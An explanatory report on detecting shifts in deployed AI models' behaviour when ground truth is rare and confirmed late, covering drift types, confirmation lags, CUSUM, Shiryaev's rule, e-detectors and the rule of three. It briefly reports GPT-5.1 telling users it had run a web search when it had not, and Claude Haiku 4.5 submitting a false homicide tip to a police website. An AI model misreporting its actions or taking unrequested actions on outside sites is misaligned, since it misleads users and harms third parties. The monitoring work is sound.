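# Detecting behavioural shifts in deployed AI models when ground truth is rare and confirmed late

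## What a behavioural shift is and why its confirmation comes late

A behavioural shift is a lasting change in how often a deployed AI model does something that matters, such as making an error or breaking a rule. Deployed models include classifiers that score card payments for fraud, credit models that rank loan applicants, diagnostic tools in hospitals, and language models that answer questions or carry out tasks as agents. A model's behaviour can change because the supplier installs a new version, users bring different requests, fraudsters change tactics, or a hospital buys a new scanner. A single bad output does not establish a shift, because measuring a rate takes many cases. Language models in particular can give different answers to the same request, so a model may give a bad answer today even if its behaviour has not changed in a year.

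Measuring a rate requires establishing what the model did in each case. *Ground truth* is the established fact about a case, such as whether the payment was fraudulent, the borrower defaulted, or the agent sent a message it had no permission to send. A *label* is the recorded verdict on a case, and it can be wrong. A label is provisional until it can no longer change, after which it is final. A change to a recorded label is a *revision*. The *confirmation lag* is the time between the model's action and the arrival of the label. The *base rate* is how often the behaviour occurs when nothing has changed.

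A monitor, meaning software and usually the people who run it, watches for shifts and produces two kinds of signal. A *flag* automatically marks a single case as suspect. An *alarm* is a declaration that behaviour as a whole has shifted. A bank's fraud system may flag thousands of payments a day without raising an alarm, because that number is normal for the bank.

The monitor's own errors, called *misclassifications*, are of three kinds. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and a missed shift is a change in behaviour that raises no alarm. In a misattribution, the change is real but the team blames the wrong cause, for instance by withdrawing a sound new model version when the users had changed. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer shifts but raises more false alarms, and it does not help with misattribution.

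### Three things that can change

Statisticians describe the stream of cases by a joint distribution P(X, y), where X is the input and y is the correct output. In breast screening, X would be the image and y whether the woman has cancer. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. It classifies changes by the part of this distribution they affect.

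The inputs can change, so that P(X) is different, which is called covariate drift. In one example, a software update to mammography equipment made the images slightly different, and the share of women whom the AI system recalled for further tests tripled, even though the model itself had not changed.

The frequency of each outcome, P(y), can change. The COVID-19 pandemic raised pneumonia rates, and models trained on data from earlier years were then used on a different mix of patients. Rotalinti and colleagues call this target drift, and others call it prior probability shift.

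The relation between input and correct output, P(y | X), can also change, which is called concept drift. For example, if a guideline committee lowers the diagnostic threshold for diabetes on HbA1c, a blood-sugar measure, some blood results that used to count as healthy now count as diabetic. A model that learned the old threshold is then wrong about patients it used to classify correctly.

These categories overlap more than their names suggest. The frequency of an outcome is an average over inputs,

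P(y) = Σₓ P(y | x) P(x),

so it cannot move unless the inputs or the relation has moved too. Authors also sort the same events differently. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list a change in how common a disease is among the causes of concept drift, where Rotalinti and colleagues file it under target drift.

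For monitoring, the more useful distinction is how visible each kind of change is before labels arrive, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out in a table. A change in the inputs is visible at once, because the system already has them. A change in outcome frequency is partly visible. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is invisible without labels if the inputs stay as they were. Fraudsters try to cause this kind of change by altering their methods while keeping their payments statistically ordinary. Monitoring still relies on the visible changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) notes that teams often have no ground truth while the system is running, so they use changes in the inputs and in the model's predictions as *proxy signals*, which are measurable at once and stand in for the missing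 labels.

Even when labels show that accuracy has dropped, the drop alone does not identify the kind of change. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that all three kinds can produce the same pattern.

All of this mostly assumes that the model stays fixed while the world changes, but a language model itself often changes. The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a habit that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator and told users it had run a web search. This habit could appear without any change in the users or in arithmetic. Rotalinti and colleagues do cover one change by the manufacturer, a new decision threshold, but they classify it as concept drift, which is slightly odd because moving a threshold doesn't change who is ill.

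### Rare, late and revised

Ground truth has three defects as evidence of a shift. The first is that the cases that matter are rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) plots how often undesired behaviours occur in real use, on a scale from 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns of conversation. In related work on its alignment blog, OpenAI estimated the rates of 19 kinds of undesired behaviour from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about twice in a sample of 200,000. Even the roughly 1.3 million conversations covered by OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, spread over several versions of GPT-5, would contain only about thirteen cases. People cannot read that many conversations to find a handful of cases, so for part of this work OpenAI used a *judge*, a model (or in other settings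 a person) that grades outputs in place of ground truth.

Labels also come late, and sometimes they cannot be obtained sooner. For example, if a model predicts whether a patient will develop diabetes within five years, a correct "yes" may be confirmed by a diagnosis the next month, but a correct "no" cannot be confirmed until the five years have passed. The delay can therefore depend on what the model predicted, so the early labels are not a representative sample of all labels.

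Finally, labels can change after someone has recorded them. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) notes that cardholders report some initially unsuspicious payments as fraud, sometimes weeks later. Until they do, a bank that treats unreported payments as genuine has those payments mislabelled, and any error rate it computes from its records is too low. A label awaiting revision is in one way worse than a late one, because it looks final instead of leaving a visible blank.

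Some labels never arrive at all. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, fold this into the definition of the lag, which they call verification latency. If T(x) is the moment the input becomes available and T(y) the moment its label does, then

V(x, y) = T(y) − T(x),

and V is infinite for a case that never gets a label. Two questions (does the label come at once or after a delay, and does every case get one or only some?) then give four settings. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) writes the same idea as a pair of conditions. The label of case k is visible at time t only if the case is one that gets a label at all and its delay Δₖ has run out, that is, k + Δₖ ≤ t. The delay may be constant, as with a periodic audit, or random. Whether a case gets a label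 can depend on the model's own decisions: an applicant whom the model turns down for a loan never has the chance to default on it.

### How long confirmation takes

The best measurements of this delay come from card fraud. Nguyen and colleagues measured the time from the first fraud on a card to the blocking of the card in a real fraud-detection system. Investigators had blocked about 1% of the compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and the large majority within a week to ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a much longer range of 30 to 180 days. The two figures probably have different end points. Blocking a card is an investigator's first verdict, but *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes outcomes that also arrive through disputes, police work and chargebacks (reversals of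 a payment after the customer complains). Neither range can include fraud that nobody notices.

Confirmation takes about ten times longer in credit. *Label-Free Detection* puts the lag at 12 to 36 months, because a loan has to run its term before the lender knows it was good. If a lender's model went wrong this spring, the defaults may not show it until well into next year, and by then the model may have approved many more loans.

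Confirmation delays vary most in medicine. Some outcomes are known within weeks, while the five-year diabetes forecast is among the slowest to confirm. In mental health, the outcome may be whether a patient ever seeks treatment, which may take weeks, months or longer to observe, according to *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026). Oversight in the meantime is limited. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

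For language models, the evidence here is a single dated incident, which gives one lag but no distribution of lags. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was running in an automated test on randomly selected web pages, not in a customer's deployment, but the website was real. According to Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7, after 81 days. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, adds that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam but not identified as written by a model.

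The 72-day figure comes from one incident, so it cannot be taken as typical, but the incident does show a difference from the older fields. A loan matures on a date set in the contract, and a cardholder eventually looks at a statement. No comparable event prompts anyone to judge an agent's action on somebody else's website. Unless the person affected complains, somebody has to go and check what the agent did.

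### What NIST found

The US standards agency NIST has collected the same complaints from practitioners. Its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with over 250 participants in total. It divides monitoring into six categories, from security to large-scale social impact. Behavioural shifts fall mainly under "functionality", which covers whether a system continues to work as intended.

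Under that heading the report lists three barriers: missing high-quality ground truth, the difficulty of detecting degradation and drift, and the overhead of tracking performance over long periods. It also notes that practitioners lack systematic tools for comparing models, and that they lack established performance baselines and the "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One workshop participant added that it was unclear what the plan is once an anomaly is found.

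NIST's report records what experts said and wrote. It does not measure how common these problems are or how much harm they cause. Its main quotation on ground truth, that labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", comes from a paper by Dolin and colleagues on predictive models in medicine. That paper expressly excludes language models, while NIST's report focuses particularly on generative systems. The point very likely applies to generative systems too. If anything, the problem is worse for them, because a free-text answer often has no single correct version, and Rao and colleagues note that evaluators without a good reference dataset often cannot decide whether a language model's output is right.

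### A running example

In an invented example, an AI assistant carries out 100,000 tasks a day. In one task out of 100,000, it does something harmful, such as passing a user's private data to an outside service. A shift then triples that rate. Investigators confirm every harmful task, but only 14 days after it happened. An automatic classifier checks each task as it finishes and flags suspicious ones. It catches most of the harmful tasks but also flags some harmless ones, at one of two assumed rates.

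| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 100,000 |
| Base rate of the harmful behaviour | 1 in 100,000 tasks, or 1 case a day |
| Rate after the shift | 3 in 100,000 tasks, or 3 cases a day |
| Confirmation lag | 14 days for every true case |
| True cases the classifier flags at once | 80% |
| Harmless tasks it wrongly flags | 1 in 10,000 (weaker classifier) or 1 in 100,000 (stronger classifier) |

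The daily figures are averages. Before anything has changed, some days will have no case and others two or three.

The base rate is the lowest value on the scale OpenAI's researchers used to plot undesired behaviour. The 14-day lag is a little longer than it takes to block most compromised cards, but far shorter than the time a loan takes to mature or the 72 days in the Philadelphia case. The example otherwise makes detection easier, because every true case is found, the lag never varies, and investigators never change a label after recording it. Gomes and colleagues would class it as delayed and fully labelled. An agent working on other people's websites belongs in their harder setting, delayed and only partly labelled, because some of the harm is never noticed.

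## How an alarm threshold trades speed against false alarms

Suppose for now that labels arrive at once, so the operators of the AI assistant know each evening how many harmful tasks it carried out that day. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, note that detectors based on a model's error rate make this assumption. Even then, one day's count is not enough to identify a shift reliably. At the base rate of one case a day, about one day in twelve brings three or more cases by chance, and three a day is the average after the shift. The monitor therefore has to add up evidence over several days, and somebody has to choose how much is enough to raise an alarm.

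### Building the detector

Shewhart's control chart, an early tool from factory quality control, raises an alarm whenever a single measurement passes a fixed limit. In the running example, a limit of six cases in a day would produce one false alarm in about 1,680 days. But after the shift, the chart would take 12 days on average to raise a true alarm, because a run of days with four or five cases would not trigger it.

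In 1954 Page proposed adding the evidence up instead, in a procedure now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It has three steps.

The first step gives each day a score, the log-likelihood ratio. If f₀(x) is the probability of seeing x cases in a day at the old rate and f₁(x) the probability at the new rate, the score is

ℓ(x) = ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ].

The score is positive when the day's count is more probable under the shifted behaviour than under normal behaviour, and negative when it is less probable. Counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate follow the Poisson distribution. If the average is 1 case a day under normal behaviour and 3 under shifted behaviour, the score for a day with x cases is x ln 3 − 2. A day with no cases scores −2, a day with one case −0.90, and a day with three cases +1.30.

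The second step keeps a running sum that never falls below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0.

The reset at zero prevents long delays in detecting a shift. Before the shift, the score averages −0.90 a day, so without the reset the sum would be about −329 after a quiet year. If a shift then raised the average to +1.30 a day, the sum would take more than eight months just to return to zero.

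In the third step, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as W reaches a threshold h. The table shows an invented nine-day run in which the shift begins on day 5 and h is 5.90. The last column is for a different rule, due to Shiryaev.

| Day | Harmful cases | Score | CUSUM sum W | Shiryaev's probability of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 1.4% |
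| 4 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3 | +1.30 | 1.30 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 2 | +0.20 | 1.49 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 4 | +2.39 | 3.89 | 56% |
| 8 | 3 | +1.30 | 5.18 | 82% |
| 9 | 3 | +1.30 | 6.48 (alarm) | 95% |

Page designed CUSUM to be easy to run, and proofs that it also performs well came later, as Veeravalli and Banerjee recount in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Lorden measured detection delay by its worst case over every possible starting time of the shift and every possible history before it, and showed in 1971 that no method does better than CUSUM on that measure as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal on the same measure, even when false alarms are not very rare. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the shift.

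Shiryaev's rule is the Bayesian version. It treats the shift's start as random, with a fixed chance ρ of starting on any given day, and tracks the probability p that the shift has already happened. Each day the rule first raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ, because the shift may have started overnight, then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x). It raises an alarm when p passes a threshold. Setting the threshold to 1 − α keeps the probability that the alarm is false at or below α. Among rules that meet a given limit on that probability, Shiryaev's has the shortest average delay.

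The table uses ρ = 0.01, or one shift in a hundred days on average. With a threshold of 90%, Shiryaev's rule would also raise its alarm on day 9. Choosing ρ is difficult. An operator whose supplier replaces the model a few times a year has some basis for an estimate, but there is little evidence for predicting when fraudsters will change tactics.

### What the threshold costs in days

The *average run length* is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. According to Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, two relations connect it to speed:

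average run length ≥ eʰ,

detection delay ≈ h / D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. It is the average score of an observation after the shift, so it measures how much evidence one observation supplies. In the running example, D = 3 ln 3 − 2, or about 1.30 a day.

For at most one false alarm a year on average, h must be ln 365, or 5.90, and the delay is 5.90 / 1.30, about 4.6 days. For one in ten years, h is ln 3,650, or 8.20, and the delay is about 6.3 days. Cutting false alarms tenfold therefore adds less than two days to the delay. The run length grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only in proportion to it, so raising the threshold adds little delay when each observation is informative.

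Reducing false alarms delays detection much more when the shift is small. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller rises from the base rate of one case a day, with a detector built for each one.

| Rate after the shift | Information per day | Delay at one false alarm a year | Delay at one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cases a day | 0.11 | 55 days | 76 days |
| 2 cases a day | 0.39 | 15 days | 21 days |
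| 3 cases a day | 1.30 | 4.6 days | 6.3 days |

In practice nobody knows the size of the shift beforehand, and a wrong guess can cause the detector to miss it. Suppose the operators built the detector for a tripling and the rate rose only to 1.5 a day. The average score would be 1.5 ln 3 − 2, or −0.35, so the sum would keep falling back to zero and would trigger an alarm only by chance. The average score is positive only above about 1.8 cases a day. Xie and colleagues describe two remedies. One recalculates the score each day with whichever new rate fits the data best, and the other averages over many possible rates. Both usually require the monitor to store and reprocess past data, because neither generally has a simple day-by-day update.

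The delays above are first-order approximations, accurate in relative terms only when the threshold is high. They leave out the amount by which the sum jumps past the threshold, among other things. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule on normally distributed data whose mean moves by one standard deviation. At a threshold of 4.6 on the log scale, dividing by the information per observation gives a delay of 9 observations, but the simulated delay was 13.9. At 11.5, the approximate delay is 22.6 and the simulated delay was 27.6. The approximation is about five observations too short in both cases, so its relative error is much smaller at the higher threshold. In the running example, the true delay is probably a little longer than 4.6 days, and the true run length is longer than a year because eʰ is only a lower bound.

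### Why a daily significance test fails

An ordinary significance test with an alarm at p < 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so false alarms accumulate when the test is repeated. If a model has not changed and each independent daily test has exactly that chance, a year of testing would produce about 18 false alarms. Many teams would try daily testing of this kind first, but Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls it a fundamental trap for practitioners who check a model continuously.

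In the running example, the figures differ slightly because cases come in whole numbers. At the base rate, the probability of three or more cases in a day is 8%, and the probability of four or more is 1.9%, so the test would raise its alarm at four. It would raise about seven false alarms a year but catch the shift in 2.8 days on average. The daily test is a Shewhart chart with a very low limit, set without considering how many false alarms it would cause.

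Repeating the test on all the data since deployment as they accumulate does not solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a stream of yes-or-no outcomes with a true rate of 60% and computed a standard lower confidence bound for that rate, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound worked as intended when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

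The textbook fix for repeated testing divides the permitted error among the tests, for example by giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². This controls false alarms. But successive tests use mostly the same data, and a correction that doesn't account for the overlap makes the bounds wider than necessary, which delays detection.

### E-processes and e-detectors

A better repair comes from betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets each day that the model's behaviour has shifted, at odds that are fair if it has not. The gambler's fortune after t days, Eₜ, is an *e-process*: a measure of evidence that is never negative and satisfies

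E[E_τ] ≤ 1

for every rule τ for deciding when to stop, as long as nothing has changed. No clever choice of when to look can push the expected fortune above the £1 stake.

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If operators set the alarm at £20, the chance of it ever going off by luck is therefore at most 5%, however often and for however long they check.

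The likelihood ratios from CUSUM give one such bet. In the running example, this bet multiplies the fortune by 3ˣe⁻² each day. At the base rate 3ˣ averages e², so the multiplier averages exactly 1 and the bet is fair. E-processes also exist for cases with no likelihood ratio, for instance when the operators know only that a score lies within certain limits and that its average should not exceed some value.

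An e-process that begins on the first day is a poor detector of a shift that begins in the third year, since by then the gambler may have lost nearly everything. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process every day and adding them all up. The gambler now puts a fresh £1 on the table each morning. If Lₙ is the day's multiplier, the total is

Mₙ = Lₙ (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

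The gambler stakes £1 a day and, if nothing has changed, can expect to hold at most £n after n days. Suppose the alarm sounds when the gambler's holdings reach £365. Expected holdings can't exceed the expected stake, so the average amount staked by then must be at least £365, and the average time to a false alarm is at least 365 days. By the same argument, a threshold of £1/α gives an average time to a false alarm of at least 1/α days, even if the data are not independent.

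Taking the largest of the daily bets instead of their sum gives Mₙ = Lₙ max(Mₙ₋₁, 1). When the multipliers Lₙ are likelihood ratios, Mₙ is the CUSUM statistic on a different scale and raises the alarm at the same moment. The sum is never smaller than the largest bet, so it reaches a given threshold at least as soon. Shin and colleagues recommend using the sum when operators cannot work out a tighter threshold for CUSUM.

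They demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margin in each basketball game from 2010 to 2018, assuming only that no margin would exceed 80 points. They looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or below to above +1. With a run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The method didn't require a model of how margins are distributed, which is relevant to language models because their monitored scores are also hard to model.

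### Ever, or how often

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is much stricter than the e-detector's limit on how often false alarms occur. Over ten years, a monitor with a run length of one year might raise ten false alarms, while one whose lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 5% will probably raise none.

Shin and colleagues show how to get the stricter guarantee from the same construction. The gambler must divide at most £1 in total among all the starting days, over an unlimited future, so later days must get less. A detector with these stakes therefore takes longer to catch a shift the later it comes, with the delay typically growing as the logarithm of the shift's starting time.

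Farran stakes 1/(τ(τ+1)) on the bet that starts on day τ, so that bet has to multiply its stake by 20τ(τ+1) to bring the total to £20. In the running example, with 1.30 units of information a day, the first-order delay is about 6 days for a shift on day 10, 9 days for a shift on day 100, and 13 days for a shift on day 1,000. CUSUM with one false alarm a year takes 4.6 days in all three cases.

For a model in service for years, the run length is usually the better target, since the operators can investigate one false alarm a year and restart the monitor. The lifetime limit is better for short deployments or for alarms whose consequences are hard to undo. It also delays detection less if the operators restart the monitor with every new model version, although each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm.

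### Alarms only for harmful changes

A detector can meet its false-alarm target and still waste people's time. If the mix of users changes and the model handles the new mix just as well, an alarm is statistically correct and practically useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas built their test to stay silent in such cases. It concerns the model's *risk*, meaning its average loss, which can simply be its error rate. The hypothesis that nothing is wrong becomes

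risk in deployment ≤ risk on the original data + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the operators choose.

The test uses a labelled sample of the original data to compute an upper confidence bound on the original risk. As labelled cases arrive from deployment, the monitor updates a lower bound on the deployment risk. These lower bounds form a *confidence sequence*, which means they all hold at once with a stated probability. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. If the upper bound and the sequence of lower bounds each have at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The loss has to be bounded, but the deployment data may keep drifting.

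Podkopaev and Ramdas set an alarm for a ten-point rise in the error rate of a network that reads handwritten digits. They then blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits within the frame. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the network's accuracy, although it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human viewer. A detector that monitored only the images could not have determined which change was harmful.

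This protection delays alarms. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a sample of 1,000 original cases put the upper bound on the original error rate about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the deployment error rate had to rise about 7.5 points above that measured rate before an alarm could sound. A late shift takes even longer to detect if the test averages over all cases since deployment. Suppose the error rate rises by 10 points after 1,000 stable cases and the tolerance is 5 points. Even with no statistical uncertainty, another 1,000 cases must pass before the average exceeds the tolerance. To get around this, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, as e-detectors do, and accepting a guarantee on the run length before a false alarm instead of one that covers the monitor's lifetime.

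A tolerance of several percentage points is also far too large for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. Their alternative, which sets the tolerance as a proportion of the original risk, would suit the running example better, though rare events cause other difficulties.

Later work defines harm the same way. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a detector that, on average, catches larger rises in risk sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) again tests the average risk since monitoring began and limits the chance of a false alarm.

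### False alarms and delays in the 2026 experiments

Farran tested PITMonitor, a monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms, against the seven drift detectors in river, a software library for streaming data. PITMonitor tracks calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens. For each case, it records where the true outcome fell in the model's predicted distribution, then ranks that position among all earlier ones. Every rank is equally likely if calibration is stable, so the monitor tests for a change by betting that some ranks will turn up more often than others.

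The experiment used 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after it. In the abrupt scenario, everything changed at once. In the gradual scenario, old and new cases were mixed half and half for the first 500 cases after the change began. In the expanding scenario, the change spread over the range of inputs in three steps. The table lists PITMonitor and the three river detectors that kept false alarms below 10%, and gives delays as the mean number of cases.

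| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Abrupt: detected, delay | Gradual: detected, delay | Expanding: detected, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |

The other four raised a false alarm in about 90% or more of streams. Farran ran all seven with the library's default settings, and tuning might improve their results a good deal.

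PITMonitor stayed within its guaranteed 5% limit on false alarms and detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. But it took more than twice as long to detect the gradual change as the abrupt one, and the expanding change was three quarters complete by the time of the average alarm. ADWIN, which compares older and newer stretches of a window of adjustable length, did better on every measure. However, it has no guarantee for the whole stream, because its limit applies to each window and the chances of error add up as the stream goes on. A stable stretch of 2,500 cases is too short to show whether that matters, so the experiment measures the performance lost to PITMonitor's guarantee but does not test the guarantee's benefit.

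Besides the shrinking stakes, PITMonitor has another weakness with late shifts. It ranks each new case against all earlier ones, so after a shift the new behaviour gradually becomes part of what counts as normal. Farran warns that if a shift follows a long stable period, the evidence may fade before it reaches the threshold. An improvement in calibration can also set off the alarm.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) keeps the comparison sample fixed instead. Reusing one sample makes successive ranks dependent, but Kuang and Xia worked out the exact probability of each next rank given the earlier ones, which is enough to set fair odds. They tested the method on corrupted photographs, monitoring the classifier's uncertainty about each image. With 20 clean images for comparison, it reached an 80% chance of detection after 28 images,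 while a standard method with a growing comparison sample took 176. With 50 clean images, the two methods took 20 and 40 images respectively.

If operators have only a few examples of normal behaviour, they may miss a shift however long they monitor the model, because new data can't tell them more about how it behaved before. Kuang and Xia prove an upper limit on the probability of detecting a shift, which applies to every method whose false-alarm guarantee holds for any distribution. Their formula gives a maximum of about 72% for a normally distributed score that moves by half a standard deviation, with 20 comparison cases and a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

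None of these experiments used conversations. Xie, a co-author of the 2021 survey, proposes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) to monitor deployed language models in the same way, by reducing each interaction to a score and setting the threshold according to the false alarms it produces under normal operation. Successive turns of a conversation depend on one another, and users adapt to the answers they get, so textbook thresholds may not give the intended false alarm rate.

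In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) calibrated five detectors, including CUSUM and ADWIN, on conversations of 100 turns. Three fairly small or old models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) tracked quantities such as budgets and stocks. Every turn had an exact answer, so labels were not delayed. Each model had 30 conversations. The questions stayed equally hard in 12 of them, and the difficulty changed on a schedule in the other 18. Şenol aimed for false alarms in at most 5% of the stable conversations and counted a detection if the alarm came within 33 turns of a change.

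With the full history in view, accuracy in the supposedly stable conversations fell from about 60% to about 10% within some twenty turns, even when the questions got no harder. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold could meet the 5% target, because the record of "normal" behaviour already included this decline.

Şenol then replaced the history with a correct summary of the task, which kept accuracy high. Rules he had developed on GPT-4o-mini still transferred badly. CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of the 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. The design was partly at fault, because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A revised CUSUM without that restriction caught 14 of 18 with Llama, but also raised a false alarm in 3 of the 12 stable conversations.

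The more general obstacle was that the records were short. In simulations with a starting accuracy of 80%, a single conversation gave an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop was about 50 points, but the real changes were 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations lowered the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. Short records also make the false-alarm rate hard to check. After 12 stable conversations with no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

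## Detecting a change in a rare behaviour with few reviews

CUSUM caught the tripling in 4.6 days because the operators knew about every harmful task, which would require reviewing all 100,000 tasks a day. Most operators can review only a small fraction of them, and the detection delay can be less than a week or more than a year depending on which tasks they choose. To separate this effect from the confirmation lag, we assume for now that reviewers reach a correct verdict on the day of the task.

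### Why the delay depends on cases found

Suppose reviewers find λ harmful cases a day on average before a shift, and the shift multiplies that number by r. The information per day is then

D = λ (r ln r − r + 1),

and the delay is h / D, as before. Multiplying the delay by the new daily number of cases, rλ, gives the number of harmful cases that reviewers will have found by the time of the alarm:

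cases needed = h r / (r ln r − r + 1).

Neither the number of tasks nor the number of reviews appears in this formula. With the threshold of 5.90 from the previous section, detecting a tenfold rise takes four cases, however long it takes to find them. Detecting a tripling takes about 14 cases, a doubling about 31, and a rise by half about 82.

The table applies this to three ways of reviewing the assistant's work. The last row uses the weaker classifier from the running example.

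| What people review | Reviews a day | Harmful cases found a day, before and after | Delay | Cases found by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 100,000 | 1 and 3 | 4.6 days | 14 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 0.01 and 0.03 | 455 days | 14 |
| Flagged tasks only | about 11 | 0.8 and 2.4 | 5.7 days | 14 |

The random sample would use up about 455,000 reviews between the shift and the alarm, and the flagged tasks about 70.

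The 455-day delay overstates how slow random review has to be. The threshold of 5.90 comes from a lower bound on the run length, and that bound is very loose when almost every day passes without a case. At 1,000 reviews a day, cases and false alarms are both a hundred times less frequent than under full review, so false alarms would be more than a century apart. Operators who would accept one false alarm a year could use a simpler rule and raise an alarm when two harmful cases are found within 47 days of each other. At the base rate, that happens by chance about once a year. After the tripling, it takes 77 days on average, which is far better than 455 but still more than ten times as long as with flagged tasks. Recalibrating the flagged-task threshold in the same way would shorten its 5.7-day delay by less than a day. An alarm based on two cases is also hard to act on, since two cases are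 too few to give a good estimate of the size of the shift.

The 47-day rule uses the time between cases instead of the number in each day or month. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019), an overview of such methods, notes that counting over fixed periods always delays detection, because the count must first build up. With daily counts the delay is at most a day, but a team that tallies harmful cases in a monthly report could detect a change weeks late.

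### What a clean review proves

Most random reviews for a rare behaviour find no cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So when n tasks contain no cases, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. A model that produces no harmful answers to 520 test prompts may still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%.

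If reviewers check 1,000 of the assistant's tasks at random in a day and find no harmful cases, they can conclude only that the harmful rate is below 300 in 100,000, which is a hundred times the rate after the shift. They would need 100 such days in a row to lower that limit to 3 in 100,000. Such a run is unlikely even without a shift, because at the base rate 100,000 random tasks include at least one harmful case 63% of the time.

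The rule has conditions that are easy to break in monitoring. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses it to decide when to stop collecting conversations with an agent. After 150 conversations in a row without a new kind of situation, fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one. The paper warns that n has to be fixed in advance, so the 95% confidence level is only approximate for someone who checks after every conversation. The count also has to restart when the mix of tasks changes.

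The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every case. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) wanted to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more in records of AI agents at work. If reviewers caught every violation, 60 clean records would be enough. The team assumed that people catch 80% of violations and an AI scanner 50%, which raises the number to about 75 for human reviewers and 120 for the scanner.

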